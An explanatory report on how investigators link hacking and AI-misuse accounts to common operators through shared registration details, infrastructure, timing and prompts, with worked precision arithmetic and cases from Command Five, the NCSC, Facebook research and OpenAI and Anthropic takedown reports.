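# Linking AI misuse incidents through shared accounts, infrastructure and style

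## What is pivoting, and how much does a shared feature prove?

Pivoting means taking a detail from one confirmed incident and searching for other incidents that share it. The detail might be a server address, the name on a registration form, a payment card or a writing habit. Analysts call the first confirmed incident or account the seed. A linking feature is anything two accounts share that may show a common operator, and a cluster is a group of accounts that an investigator judges to be connected.

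Pivoting comes from computer security, where analysts use it to trace hacking campaigns. It can also help companies that sell access to AI models through chat products or a model API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Most of their customers are harmless, but some use the models to write scam messages, hacking tools or propaganda. A single operator (the person or organisation that directs an account, who may differ from its registered owner) can spread this work over many accounts. If the company bans only the account it noticed, the operator can continue with the others.

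Pivoting is a way to find other accounts run by the same operator, but innocent customers often share addresses, software and turns of phrase with wrongdoers. A false link, which connects accounts run by different operators, can lead to an innocent customer losing access. An analyst therefore needs to know how strongly a match suggests a shared operator before acting on it.

### One registrant, several domains

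In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, the South Korean company that ran the social network CyWorld and the web portal Nate, and stole the personal details of up to 35 million people. Command Five's *SK Hack by an Advanced Persistent Threat* (2011) maps the attackers' servers and domains, largely from registration records. Anyone who registers a domain supplies contact details, and an analyst can search for those details to find every other domain registered with them.

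The seed was a domain that other investigators had tied to the database leak, registered to a "Lee Cooper". The reverse search found six more domains that Lee Cooper had registered on the same day in April 2011, and two more from 25 July, the day before the attackers entered the user databases. One of those two had "nate" in its name.

Anyone can type "Lee Cooper" into a form, so the match alone was weak evidence. Command Five also found a link that did not depend on the registration details. An address under one of the six domains had earlier pointed to the same South Korean server as another domain reportedly involved in the hack, and a known piece of malware had used it to fetch instructions.

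Two other matches in the same investigation were much weaker. The domain that the malware inside SK Communications contacted was registered to "Guangming Wang", a name that appeared on roughly 400 domains. Command Five thought the registrant might be an intermediary who registers domains for other people. Several of the suspicious domains had also shown nearly identical web pages about cash advances and debt consolidation, but the firm warned that the page might be a service provider's template. All of these matches were close, but they differed in how many unconnected people could have produced them.

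### The Diamond Model

Security analysts often organise this kind of search with a scheme from *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013), written for the US Department of Defense. The scheme breaks every intrusion into events, each with four corners: an adversary uses some capability (a tool or technique), over some infrastructure (servers, domains, email accounts), against a victim. Lines between the corners mark relationships that an analyst can use, so someone who knows one corner may be able to work out its neighbours.

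Their own example runs through five steps:

1. A victim discovers malware on its network.
2. Analysts take the malware apart and find the domain from which it receives commands.
3. They look up the domain and get the IP address of the server behind it.
4. They search the victim's firewall logs for that address and find more infected machines.
5. They check who registered the address, which may reveal something about the adversary.

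Each step after the discovery needs a separate data source. Without the firewall logs, the analyst cannot take step four, however good the lead. Caltagirone and colleagues describe pivoting as hypothesis testing, in which each element suggests a guess about what else should exist and the next search strengthens or weakens it. They give each corner of each event its own confidence value, and note that the lines of the diamond mark only what an analyst might find. The adversary corner is usually empty at first.

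The scheme also applies to AI misuse, with some adjustment. The operator is the adversary. Accounts, payment cards and network addresses are infrastructure. Prompt templates and the software an operator builds around the model are capability. The victims are the operator's targets, and operators sometimes name them in their prompts.

### What a model provider can see

A provider's records differ from product to product. Customers of a chat website leave traces of their browser and device, but customers of a model API usually connect from a server, so the provider learns little about the person renting it. The main kinds of data are listed below, each with an innocent reason why two accounts might match.

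| Data | Examples | Innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Name, email address, phone number, organisation | Colleagues sign up under one company domain |
| Payment | Card, billing address | An employer or parent pays for several people |
| Device | Browser and hardware traits, cookies | A library or school has shared machines |
| Network | IP address, hosting company | An office, campus or VPN puts many people behind one address |
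| Timing | Hours of activity, bursts of requests | Customers live in one time zone or run scheduled jobs |
| Prompts | Instructions, templates, uploaded files | People copy a published template or use the same program |
| Outputs | Generated text, code, tool commands | Similar requests produce similar answers |

Unlike other investigators, an AI provider has the attacker's prompts and the model's outputs. A network defender, such as a company's security team, sees an attack when it reaches its target. The defender has malicious files, server logs and infected machines, but the visible source of the attack is often an intermediary's computer. A provider may have records of the attacker's preparations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage operator who used the Claude models to plan targets, register domains and build malware. Whenever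 a security product detected the malware, the operator's AI agents modified and rebuilt it. A defender who relied on file signatures would have had to start again with each new version, while Anthropic could observe the process that produced every version. Anthropic also learned a handle that one of the operators used.

Social media accounts follow, repost and reply to one another in the open, so an analyst can map who amplifies whom. Accounts on a model API don't interact or share an audience, so the provider has to infer any relationship from the data in the table. It may also never learn whether an operator published the text or ran the code.

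Some of that data may be missing. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers, so an investigator who arrives a week later has only the account, payment and network records, much like an investigator at any other online business.

### Rarity

A shared feature is stronger evidence that two accounts are connected when it is rare among unrelated accounts.

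Suppose one operator runs 20 accounts and connects them all through one address of a VPN, a service that sends many customers' traffic through shared addresses. In total, 5,000 accounts use that address, including the operator's 20. If an analyst flags every account on the address, the precision, meaning the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operator, is 20 out of 5,000, or 0.4%.

The analyst then notices that the seed account's prompts all follow an unusual template. The operator's other accounts also use it, as do about five (0.1%) of the 4,980 unrelated accounts. If the analyst flags only the accounts that match on both address and template, 20 out of about 25 are correct, which raises precision to about 80%.

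Suppose instead that the template comes with a client program, which people install to talk to the model, and that 1,000 of the unrelated accounts run it. The same two matches now pick out 1,020 accounts, and precision falls to about 2%.

| Illustrative evidence | Operator's accounts | Unrelated accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN address only | 20 | 4,980 | 0.4% |
| Address and a rare template | 20 | about 5 | about 80% |
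| Address and a template from a common program | 20 | 1,000 | about 2% |

The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the match = odds before the match × (share of the operator's accounts with the feature ÷ share of unrelated accounts with the feature)

From the VPN address alone, the odds that a random account using it belongs to the operator are 20 to 4,980, or 1 to 249. The rare template multiplies those odds by 1,000, to about 4 to 1, because all of the operator's accounts have it and only one unrelated account in a thousand does. The template from the common program multiplies the original odds by only 5, to about 1 to 50.

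The second fraction has to be measured in the right population. A template might be very rare across a provider's customer base but common behind one VPN address, for instance if the same program sets up both the template and the VPN. An analyst who measured rarity across the whole platform would then estimate 80% when the true figure was 2%. Benign coordination, such as a class doing one assignment, causes the same error.

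The example also makes the favorable assumption that all 20 of the operator's accounts use the template. If only ten did, precision would drop to about 67% and the analyst would miss half of the operator's accounts. Even at 80% precision, one in five flagged accounts belongs to someone else.

Analysts make the same check with real data. ThreatConnect, a security company, was tracking Fancy Bear, a hacking group widely linked to Russian military intelligence, and noticed that the group's servers repeatedly used security certificates with the same line of text, which gave a London location, an organisation called "Security" and a unit called "IT". To find out how common that line was, the researchers searched internet-wide scans and found 47 certificates with it. At least 23 of them carried domain names already associated with Fancy Bear attacks, and many of the rest had appeared in the company's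 separate research on the group's hosting. ThreatConnect still warned that anyone could create a certificate with the same text, and described the link to Fancy Bear only as probable.

The same researchers found almost nothing with the registration search that had worked so well on Lee Cooper. Of the 33 email addresses they found that had been used to register the domains, only one had been used to register a second domain. The usefulness of a linking feature depends partly on how careless the operator has been with it.

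Analysts can also build the rarity argument into software. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) describes a system at the security company FireEye, which then had 50 named hacking groups and thousands of unnamed clusters on file. The system scores each term in a group's file, such as a malware family, by multiplying the term's share of the group's recorded malware by the natural logarithm of the inverse of the term's frequency across all groups. A technique that every group uses has a logarithm of zero, so its score is zero, while a malware family found in one group out of a hundred has a logarithm of about 4.6. The software then measures how similar two groups' scores are on each topic and combines the results into a single similarity figure.

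FireEye needed examples of right and wrong matches to decide how much each topic should count, but it had very few. Its data scientists made more by drawing random samples from well-established groups and treating two samples from the same group as a true match. This method tests whether the software can reproduce groupings that analysts had already made. If those analysts had mistakenly merged two operators, the software would learn to treat them as one. Berninger reports that the system helped find or justify dozens of merges within its first months, with analysts reviewing its suggestions.

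Some features are so common that sharing them proves little. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing a company's defences, is also popular with criminals. It accounted for more than half of the control servers that Recorded Future linked to such testing tools in 2025, and Recorded Future judges that most of these tools have both legitimate and malicious users (*2025 Year in Review*, 2026). Two intrusions that both involve Cobalt Strike may have nothing else in common. AI misuse has equivalents, such as the publicly available frameworks that, according to Anthropic, automate most steps of an attack for anyone who downloads them.

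The *Threat Attribution Framework* from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, gives each type of evidence a fixed grade, with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for how credibly the evidence ties to an actor. A single IP address gets D4, while a custom-built malware loader gets A2 because somebody had to make it and will probably use it again. The grades keep different analysts consistent, but they are expert judgements, not measured error rates.

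### Errors over several pivots

Investigators usually pivot more than once, using the accounts found in one step as starting points for the next, so errors carry over. Suppose each step has a precision of 0.8 when it starts from a correct account, and a wrong account leads only to more wrong ones. Then 80% of the accounts found in the first step are correct, but only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of those found in the second and about 51% of those found in the third. Almost half the accounts added in the third step are therefore innocent.

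Precision is somewhat higher for the cluster as a whole than for its newest members. With 100 new accounts at each step, about 195 of the 300 would be correct, or 65%. But the calculation also assumes that wrong accounts lead to no more new accounts than right ones do. That is optimistic, because a wrong account may well have been added through a busy address or a popular program. If each wrong account brought in five new accounts at the second step instead of one, precision at that step would fall from 64% to about 36%.

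Caltagirone and colleagues describe the same process in their own field. An analyst groups two unrelated intrusions because both used the same public tool or shared hosting. The group's definition then includes features of both, so the next search matches more unrelated activity. They recommend periodically re-examining groups and clustering them again. Analysts can also compare each new account with the seed as well as with the account that led to it. The shared server in the SK Communications case provided this kind of check because it separately linked one of Lee Cooper's other domains to the hack.

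### Connected accounts, common operators and names

"These accounts are connected" is a much weaker claim than "one operator runs these accounts", and neither identifies the operator. Attribution, which means naming the operator behind a cluster, needs separate evidence.

The research team Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a framework in 2025 that keeps these claims apart:

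- **Activity cluster.** Analysts group events that share indicators, methods, victims or timing, and write down why they think the overlap is more than coincidence. They do not need to know who is responsible.
- **Temporary threat group.** Analysts are confident that a single actor is behind the activity. Unit 42 normally watches for at least six months first, to avoid lumping unrelated opportunists together.
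- **Named threat actor.** Analysts have strong evidence from several reliable sources, with multiple items at all four corners of the Diamond Model.

A model provider can find a real connection between activities that have no common operator. Two people in one office may share an IP address. A reseller relay passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, so strangers end up using the same account. Theft can also connect an owner to activity they had no part in. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the credential that lets its software use the model, and ran attacks with it for roughly three weeks. An analyst who correctly linked that key to the attacks would still have been wrong to conclude that its owner was behind them.

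Even "one operator" can be hard to define. The same criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. Anthropic found several clusters, each with its own tools and ways of working, but concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one overall operation. Whether the clusters count as one operator or several depends on how much the collective directs its affiliates.

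A provider can often ban a set of accounts without knowing who runs them. It needs good evidence that the accounts share an abusive operator, and the operator's nationality or employer adds little. The operator's identity matters more to governments, victims and the public, but the evidence for it tends to be circumstantial. ThreatConnect found that most of the certificates and domains in its set were created between 06:00 and 14:00 GMT, which fits a working day in Moscow but also, as the company acknowledged, anywhere else in that time zone. The pattern could therefore support an existing attribution to Fancy Bear, but would hardly have been enough to identify the group on its own. In its suspected Russian espionage case, Anthropic wrote that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting" that linked the actor to the group known as Midnight Blizzard.

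### When a shared tool misled the analysts

In November 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about two hacking tools, Neuron and Nautilus. It had seen Turla, a group it suspects is based in Russia, use them, often on networks where Turla had already installed its long-standing tool, Snake. NCSC's *Turla group using Neuron and Nautilus tools alongside Snake malware* (2017) describes the two tools as part of Turla's wider campaign and adds that they can also operate without Snake. An investigator who found Neuron alone on a server therefore had good reason to suspect Turla.

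Two years later the agency revised its account. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) concludes that both tools were "very likely Iranian in origin" and that the people behind them almost certainly did not know Turla was using them. Turla had broken into an Iranian group's servers and taken what it needed to run the tools itself. It also scanned for a related Iranian backdoor in at least 35 countries to enter networks the Iranians had already compromised. In some cases, someone using an address associated with Iranian hackers had installed the tool, and Turla's servers later connected to the same copy.

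The 2017 observation that Turla used these tools was correct, but treating them as Turla's own was a mistake. Anyone who pivoted from a Turla intrusion through Neuron would have reached a large group of victims in the Middle East, some with no trace of Snake, and could easily have blamed Turla for Iranian operations. Neuron was rarer than common tools like Cobalt Strike and looked like the kind of custom software that TrendAI grades A2, but even a very rare feature can have two users if one stole it from the other.

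The limited sample of victims probably made the mistake harder to see. The 2017 warning covered Turla's use of the tools against British targets, where they appeared alongside Snake. The correction came after NCSC, the US National Security Agency and other partners had analysed more victims and servers, including those in the Middle East. The tools had looked unique to one operator because the analysts had seen too little of the other operator's activity.

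Besides theft, two groups can end up in the same trail of evidence because one breaks in and another exploits the access. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, reports a shift towards such attacks and warns that pivoting between the corners of the Diamond Model can then give inaccurate results. Both groups have the same victim, so an analyst who treats that overlap as proof of a common operator will merge them into one. To keep them apart, the analyst has to establish who controlled the access at each stage. NCSC did this by comparing which group's servers had installed a tool with which group's servers had connected to it afterwards.

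## What has research on influence operations shown about finding coordinated accounts?

The investigators in the SK Communications and Turla cases followed one lead at a time. Social media companies have to compare hundreds of millions of accounts, so their engineers and outside researchers developed computational methods to find features that link accounts. They developed these methods to combat spam, fake "likes" and influence operations, which are coordinated, deceptive efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them.

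### From posts to behaviour

Moderators who judge posts one at a time will miss most influence operations. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy at the time, wrote that most of what these campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech from real supporters. Operators use deceptive accounts to hide who runs the campaign, make it look more popular than it is, or get around Facebook's enforcement. Facebook therefore removed networks for how they behaved, and had announced more than 50 such takedowns in the preceding year.

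Facebook used the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" so often in 2018 that Gleicher (2018) presented a video to explain it. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defined it as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at its centre. Facebook renamed itself Meta later in 2021 and has since widened the rule. The current version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy no longer requires that operators aim to influence public debate. It covers any sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or appear authentic.

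Coordination alone does not break this rule, since party volunteers and fan clubs coordinate too. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), argued that coordination and authenticity are both matters of degree, so deciding where to draw the line involves a value judgement. Researchers can calculate how closely accounts act together, but a person still has to decide whether the accounts are deceiving anyone.

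### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, described a general method that includes several earlier ones as special cases:

1. Choose an action that unrelated people would seldom share, such as posting the same images or posting at the same moments.
2. Record which accounts shared which items, and drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
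3. Give popular items less weight.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the pairs that score above a threshold.
6. Treat all accounts that the remaining pairs connect, directly or through other accounts, as one group.
7. Inspect the groups by hand.

A simple measure of similarity is the Jaccard coefficient:

similarity of A and B = items that both accounts shared ÷ items that either account shared

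Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, and three of them, A, B and C, each posted two obscure links and two popular news stories. A and B posted the same obscure links, while A and C posted the same news stories. Each pair has two of its six different links in common, so both pairs score 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. But only five accounts posted each obscure link, while 500 posted each news story.

An analyst can correct for this by weighting each link by the natural logarithm of all accounts divided by the accounts that posted it. An obscure link then gets ln(1,000 ÷ 5), about 5.3, and a news story gets ln(1,000 ÷ 500), about 0.69. FireEye's software used the same kind of logarithm to discount common malware. In two of their studies, Pacheco and colleagues combined such weights with cosine similarity. For accounts that posted each link once, the formula is:

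similarity of A and B = sum of the squared weights of their common links ÷ (length of A × length of B)

An account's length is the square root of the sum of its squared link weights, which is about 7.6 for each account here.

| Pair | Links in common | Jaccard | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Two obscure links | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| A and C | Two news stories | 0.33 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, A and B stay connected and C drops out. But suppose there are two more accounts, D and E. D scores 0.6 with B, and E scores 0.6 with D but shares nothing with A or B. A, B, D and E all end up in one group because a chain of strong pairs connects them. A single false link can therefore merge two operators' accounts, as it can when an analyst pivots several times. Raising the threshold makes such mergers rarer, but it also excludes some accounts that do belong to the same operator.

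### Five tests on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of shared action.

| Shared action | Setting | Rule for connecting two accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the same account name at different times | Twitter in general | Any shared name | 7,879 connected accounts |
| Posting the same or similar images | Hong Kong protests | Top 1% of similarity scores | 315 accounts in three main groups, one for the protests and two against |
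| Using hashtags in the same order | 2018 US midterm elections | Identical sequence of at least five in one day | 1,809 accounts over about three months |
| Retweeting the same posts | The White Helmets, a volunteer group in Syria | Top 0.5% of similarity scores | Separate groups for and against the White Helmets |
| Posting in the same half-hour periods | Cryptocurrencies | Top 0.5% of similarity scores | Groups promoting particular coins, among other spam |

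Some of the groups were plainly deceptive. Six accounts passed seven names among themselves, including one that sounded like a pro-Trump movement and another that sounded anti-Trump, and posed as political fundraisers for both sides. Others are harder to judge, such as the largest group with matching hashtags on one day in October 2018. Its 404 accounts had posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were acting together, but the app connected them, much as a popular client program can connect an AI provider's customers.

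In two of the three studies for which Pacheco and colleagues had bot scores, most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so software that looks for bots would have missed them. Pacheco and colleagues also warned that similar content does not by itself prove coordination, because the share button on a news site gives everyone who clicks it the same text.

The researchers inspected accounts by hand to judge precision, which varied with the setting. It was high for accounts that retweeted many of the same posts about the White Helmets, but low in the cryptocurrency study, where matching accounts by timing often found coordinated accounts whose synchronised posts had nothing to do with cryptocurrencies.

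### Lockstep behaviour at Facebook

Facebook had been using similar ideas against fraud for years. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) described a system that searched for users who liked the same Pages at around the same time, which the researchers called lockstep behaviour. A group was suspicious if at least a set number of users had all liked at least a set number of the same Pages, with the likes for each Page within a fixed time window. The researchers gave example limits of 20 users, five Pages and one week, but Facebook kept the real limits secret. A looser version of the rule allowed each user to miss a few of the Pages.

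The rule relies on sellers of likes having few accounts. Facebook already blocked many fake accounts and made real ones hard to steal, so sellers had to use the same accounts for many Pages. Ordinary users who like the same Page in the same week seldom go on to like four more Pages together.

Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that the system caught in February 2013 and found deceit behind every one. Only five involved fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had generated the likes in another 13, and other malware, stolen passwords or trickery had generated them in the last four. So many of the accounts belonged to people who had lost control of them, like the company in Anthropic's report whose API key criminals stole. Facebook removed some of the accounts' recent likes and blocked them from liking Pages for a month.

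The researchers also planted 20 attacks in artificial data to see how many the system would find. In a single run, it caught nearly all the users in the larger attacks and flagged no innocent ones, but it had trouble with attacks just big enough to meet the definition.

CopyCatch relied on the fact that a user can like a Page only once. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that people repeat, such as logging in. Their system, SynchroTrap, counts two actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a Page or an IP address, and happen within a set time of each other. The Jaccard coefficient then becomes:

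similarity of A and B = matched actions ÷ (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions)

If account A logs in from an address 10 times in a week, account B logs in from it 12 times, and 8 of those logins match, their similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 12 − 8), or 0.57. The time condition matters because a few addresses each carried more than 100,000 Facebook users a day, and far fewer pairs of accounts would repeatedly use such an address at the same times than would simply share it.

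In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram:

| Action | Object that accounts had to share | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in samples checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | Followed account | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
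| Logging in | IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's other systems had caught only about 12,000 of the 564,000 accounts in the login group. This is strong evidence that comparing accounts can reveal abuse that looks harmless when each account is examined alone.

The near-perfect precision depended partly on ignoring small groups. Facebook's security team set a minimum of 200 accounts because almost all the accounts in larger groups turned out to be malicious. The figures are therefore little evidence of how well the method would work on an operator with 20 accounts. They also leave out the accounts SynchroTrap missed, since staff checked samples only of those it flagged.

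### Ordinary communities that look coordinated

Innocent people are more likely to behave like a political campaign than like a seller of fake likes. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) tested whether coordination measures could distinguish disinformation campaigns from innocent activity. They compared ten campaigns from Twitter's public archive of suspected state-backed operations with tweets from members of the US Congress and UK Parliament, security researchers and randomly chosen accounts. The dataset contained about 166 million tweets.

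For each community, the researchers built six networks a day. One connected accounts that posted the same link within a minute of each other, another did the same for hashtags, and another recorded who retweeted whom. They measured seven properties of each network, such as the number of accounts and the size of the largest connected group. They then trained a classifier on these 42 measurements to decide whether a community's activity belonged to an influence operation.

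The table gives the results when the researchers pooled each community's activity by week. Recall is the share of campaign activity that the classifier caught, and F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only when both are high.

| Test | Campaigns to ordinary communities | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later activity by campaigns seen in training | 5 to 15 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
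| Campaigns and communities not seen in training | 5 to 15 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Campaigns and communities not seen in training | 2 to 18 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The classifier was very good at recognising campaigns that were in its training data. When it was tested on new campaigns, with nine ordinary communities for every campaign, more than seven in ten of its positive results were false.

Campaigns would be even rarer on a real platform, which would lower a classifier's precision. A classifier that catches 72% of campaigns and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary communities has a precision of about 29% if one community in ten is a campaign, but about 3.5% if one in a hundred is.

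Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days the classifier most often got wrong. On three of them, a public event had prompted politicians to post together. Members of Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address on one day and to the president's declaration of a national emergency on another, and British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday on the third. The researchers could not tie the other seven days to any event, and those days had relatively little coordinated activity. Filtering out big news days would therefore not have solved the problem.

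The campaigns also differed. A Saudi operation relied on identical tweets for most of 2018 and then moved to shared links and hashtags, while a Turkish one kept a steady mix throughout. Knowing one campaign's habits therefore helped little in finding another. This favours pivoting over a general search for anything that seems coordinated, because pivoting starts from a confirmed account and looks for that operator's habits.

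Even two real influence operations can resemble each other without sharing an operator. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia* (Gleicher, 2019) reports that Facebook removed two operations from Russia that used similar tactics, but found no links between them. Shared targets can also mislead investigators, as they can in hacking cases. *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (DFRLab, 2026) describes two campaigns that targeted the same Facebook pages run by Filipino activists. A domestic network aligned with the state accused the activists of links to communist insurgents, while a Chinese network used the pages to attack the Philippine government.

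### When AI writes the posts

Matching text was one of the easiest ways to find an influence operation when its accounts copied and pasted messages, but a language model can word one message in thousands of ways. Pacheco and colleagues foresaw this in 2020 and compared the order of hashtags partly because they expected hashtags to survive paraphrasing.

Every coordinated inauthentic network described in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automated production of text and video. One commercial operation in Israel connected its accounts to an AI company's API and mass-produced comments that fitted the posts they appeared under. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts in that case.

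Meta found the networks through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, and concluded that these signals still work. The evidence is biased, because an operation that avoided all of those signals would not be in the report. Meta also did not measure how much less useful text matching had become, but its cases show that operators who vary their text and images often leave other links between their accounts.

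The largest example is a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that filled Facebook groups with AI-generated pictures and emotional religious or political posts. Its operators told people who responded that they had won a prize and asked them to buy gift cards to claim it. Meta removed the network under its rules on fraud and scams, not those on coordinated inauthentic behavior, but the investigation relied on the same kind of evidence.

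Two features connected the accounts. Many posts contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns, much as advertisers do. A few devices also controlled a disproportionate number of accounts. The accounts claimed to be in many countries, but Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria.

Both features came from the needs of running such a large operation. Someone managing half a million accounts has to know which posts are bringing in victims, and buying a separate device for each account would be expensive. AI makes the posts easier to write but does not remove either need. A shared coded string is also much stronger evidence of coordination than a similar picture or sentiment, because unrelated users have no reason to include it.

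In another case, Meta disabled about 575,000 accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. The accounts had done almost nothing, so lockstep detection would have had few posts or connections to compare. Meta noticed that software seemed to have generated their Hindi names, in combinations a native speaker would be very unlikely to use, and that their registrations differed from those of ordinary users. It believes someone was storing the accounts to make them look older and more trustworthy before using them in scams. The people who create such accounts may not be the ones who use them, so a shared origin would not prove a shared operator.

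### What a model provider can reuse

Much of this research depends on actions that customers of a model API never take.

| Signal | On social media | On a model API |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, follows and retweets | Accounts act on the same public target | Absent |
| Links, hashtags and images | Accounts post them | Present only if customers put them in prompts or the model produces them |
| Text | Posts and comments | Prompts and outputs, unless the customer has zero data retention |
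| Timing | Time of each post or login | Time of each request |
| IP address | Usually a home, office or phone network | Often a rented server |
| Device | Browser or phone | Rarely available, though chat websites have it |
| Account details | Public profile and registration | Registration and payment |

Once a provider has chosen a shared action to compare, the remaining steps carry over almost unchanged. If the action is using a particular prompt template, the provider can weight the template by its rarity, compare accounts and extract groups, as Pacheco and colleagues did with retweets. CopyCatch is harder to adapt because it needs a list of targets that several accounts have acted on. The provider would have to find those targets in the prompts, and an operator may not mention them there.

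SynchroTrap's login test is the closest match, since it needs only an account, an IP address and a time, but it might be less precise when applied to API requests. Cao and colleagues traced a noticeable share of the malicious activity to hosting companies and cloud services such as Amazon's. Honest API customers also run their software there, and many schedule jobs to start on the hour. Hundreds of unrelated accounts could therefore send requests from neighbouring servers at the same moment every day. A provider would have to measure how often that happens before treating synchronised requests as suspicious.

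Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that when a provider has only the prompts, expanding from some of a campaign's known accounts worked far better than searching for the group without any. This fits the gap that Vargas and colleagues found between familiar and unfamiliar campaigns.

Outsiders will find it harder to check results about AI misuse than about influence operations on Twitter. Twitter published the posts of campaigns it had removed, and researchers could collect ordinary tweets to compare with them. Vargas and colleagues made this comparison and found that Congress's activity on Twitter could resemble an influence operation. Prompts are usually private, so in most cases only the provider can count how many innocent customers fit the same pattern as the suspected accounts.

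## What do AI companies' takedown reports reveal about how accounts were linked?

Most public evidence about how AI companies link accounts comes from takedown reports, which they publish after banning a group of users. The companies usually describe an operation's aims and output in detail but reveal less about how investigators linked the accounts. Outsiders can best follow the steps that lead off the company's platform to public posts and websites.

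### OpenAI's "Tech and Tariffs" case

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an investigation that outsiders can follow almost step by step. The company had banned a cluster of accounts, likely from China, that had generated short comments and political cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. It named the campaign "Tech and Tariffs".

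The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and repeatedly used terms associated with China's public security system, for example when asking for risk assessments of protests. OpenAI does not say which account it found first, how many it banned or what connected them. Language and VPN use would be weak evidence of a link, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so anyone using it there has to get around the block. The police terms are rarer and so would be better evidence, but they are shared by a whole profession.

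OpenAI then found the comments and cartoons on X, where accounts that looked fake had posted them. This match is the strongest link in the case because OpenAI can see what its model produced, and strangers could not have copied the material before it went online. They could have copied a cartoon afterwards, though, and two people who ask for a very short comment on the same subject may get nearly the same words. The match is therefore most convincing for accounts that posted an item first or posted several items.

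The investigation next led to a second network on X. Since late 2025, OpenAI had identified accounts claiming that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI calls these claims entirely false. None of the accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so prompts and outputs could not connect them to the first network, and the evidence came from their public behavior instead.

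Some of the accounts had reposted a post from the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign alleging that US intelligence agencies hacked mobile networks, and they repeatedly interacted with the campaign's accounts. One repost is weak evidence of a link because anyone can repost anything. Repeated reposts are stronger evidence here because most of the campaign's posts got little or no engagement, so few strangers would have come across them.

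Accounts from both networks had also quoted the same post by an unrelated, verified user within a few hours of each other. Vargas and colleagues' study of Twitter campaigns used a much stricter time limit, connecting accounts only if they posted the same link within a minute. A popular post can attract many unrelated quotes in an afternoon, so OpenAI checked all the accounts that had quoted this one. They all looked inauthentic, because they dated from late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted only a few times. X also appears to have suspended them all without prompting from OpenAI.

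This is the right kind of check, because it measures how many unrelated people share the feature. However, it depends on OpenAI's judgement of who was inauthentic, and a genuine newcomer to X also has few followers and posts. X's suspensions support that judgement but do not show that one operator ran all the accounts, since X can suspend an account as fake without knowing who runs it. Someone who sells reposts could also have served two separate clients, much as the sellers of "likes" on Facebook served many. Together, the reposts and quotes are moderate evidence that the networks were connected and weaker evidence of a common operator. OpenAI's description of the second network as "likely" part of the first is about right.

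OpenAI was also investigating people who had attacked its reputation. A false link could mislabel a dissatisfied customer as a Chinese propagandist, so X's separate decision to suspend the accounts is an especially useful check.

The last link was through pictures of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The X account that posted one of the cartoons had also posted these pictures, which accounts from an earlier operation called "Nine-emdash Line" had shared. OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". The link is weak because the pictures were already public and only one account provided the overlap. If OpenAI had treated the two operations as one, its next search would have started from the accounts of both.

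OpenAI also did not name the operator. It thought the accounts likely supported the interests of the Chinese Communist Party but could not establish which institution their users worked for.

### One prompt, six accounts

Matching text can link social media accounts to each other as well as to a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a case named "Fish Food", in which the company banned accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. One account had more than 600,000 followers and another had 827, and none of the six declared any connection to Rybar.

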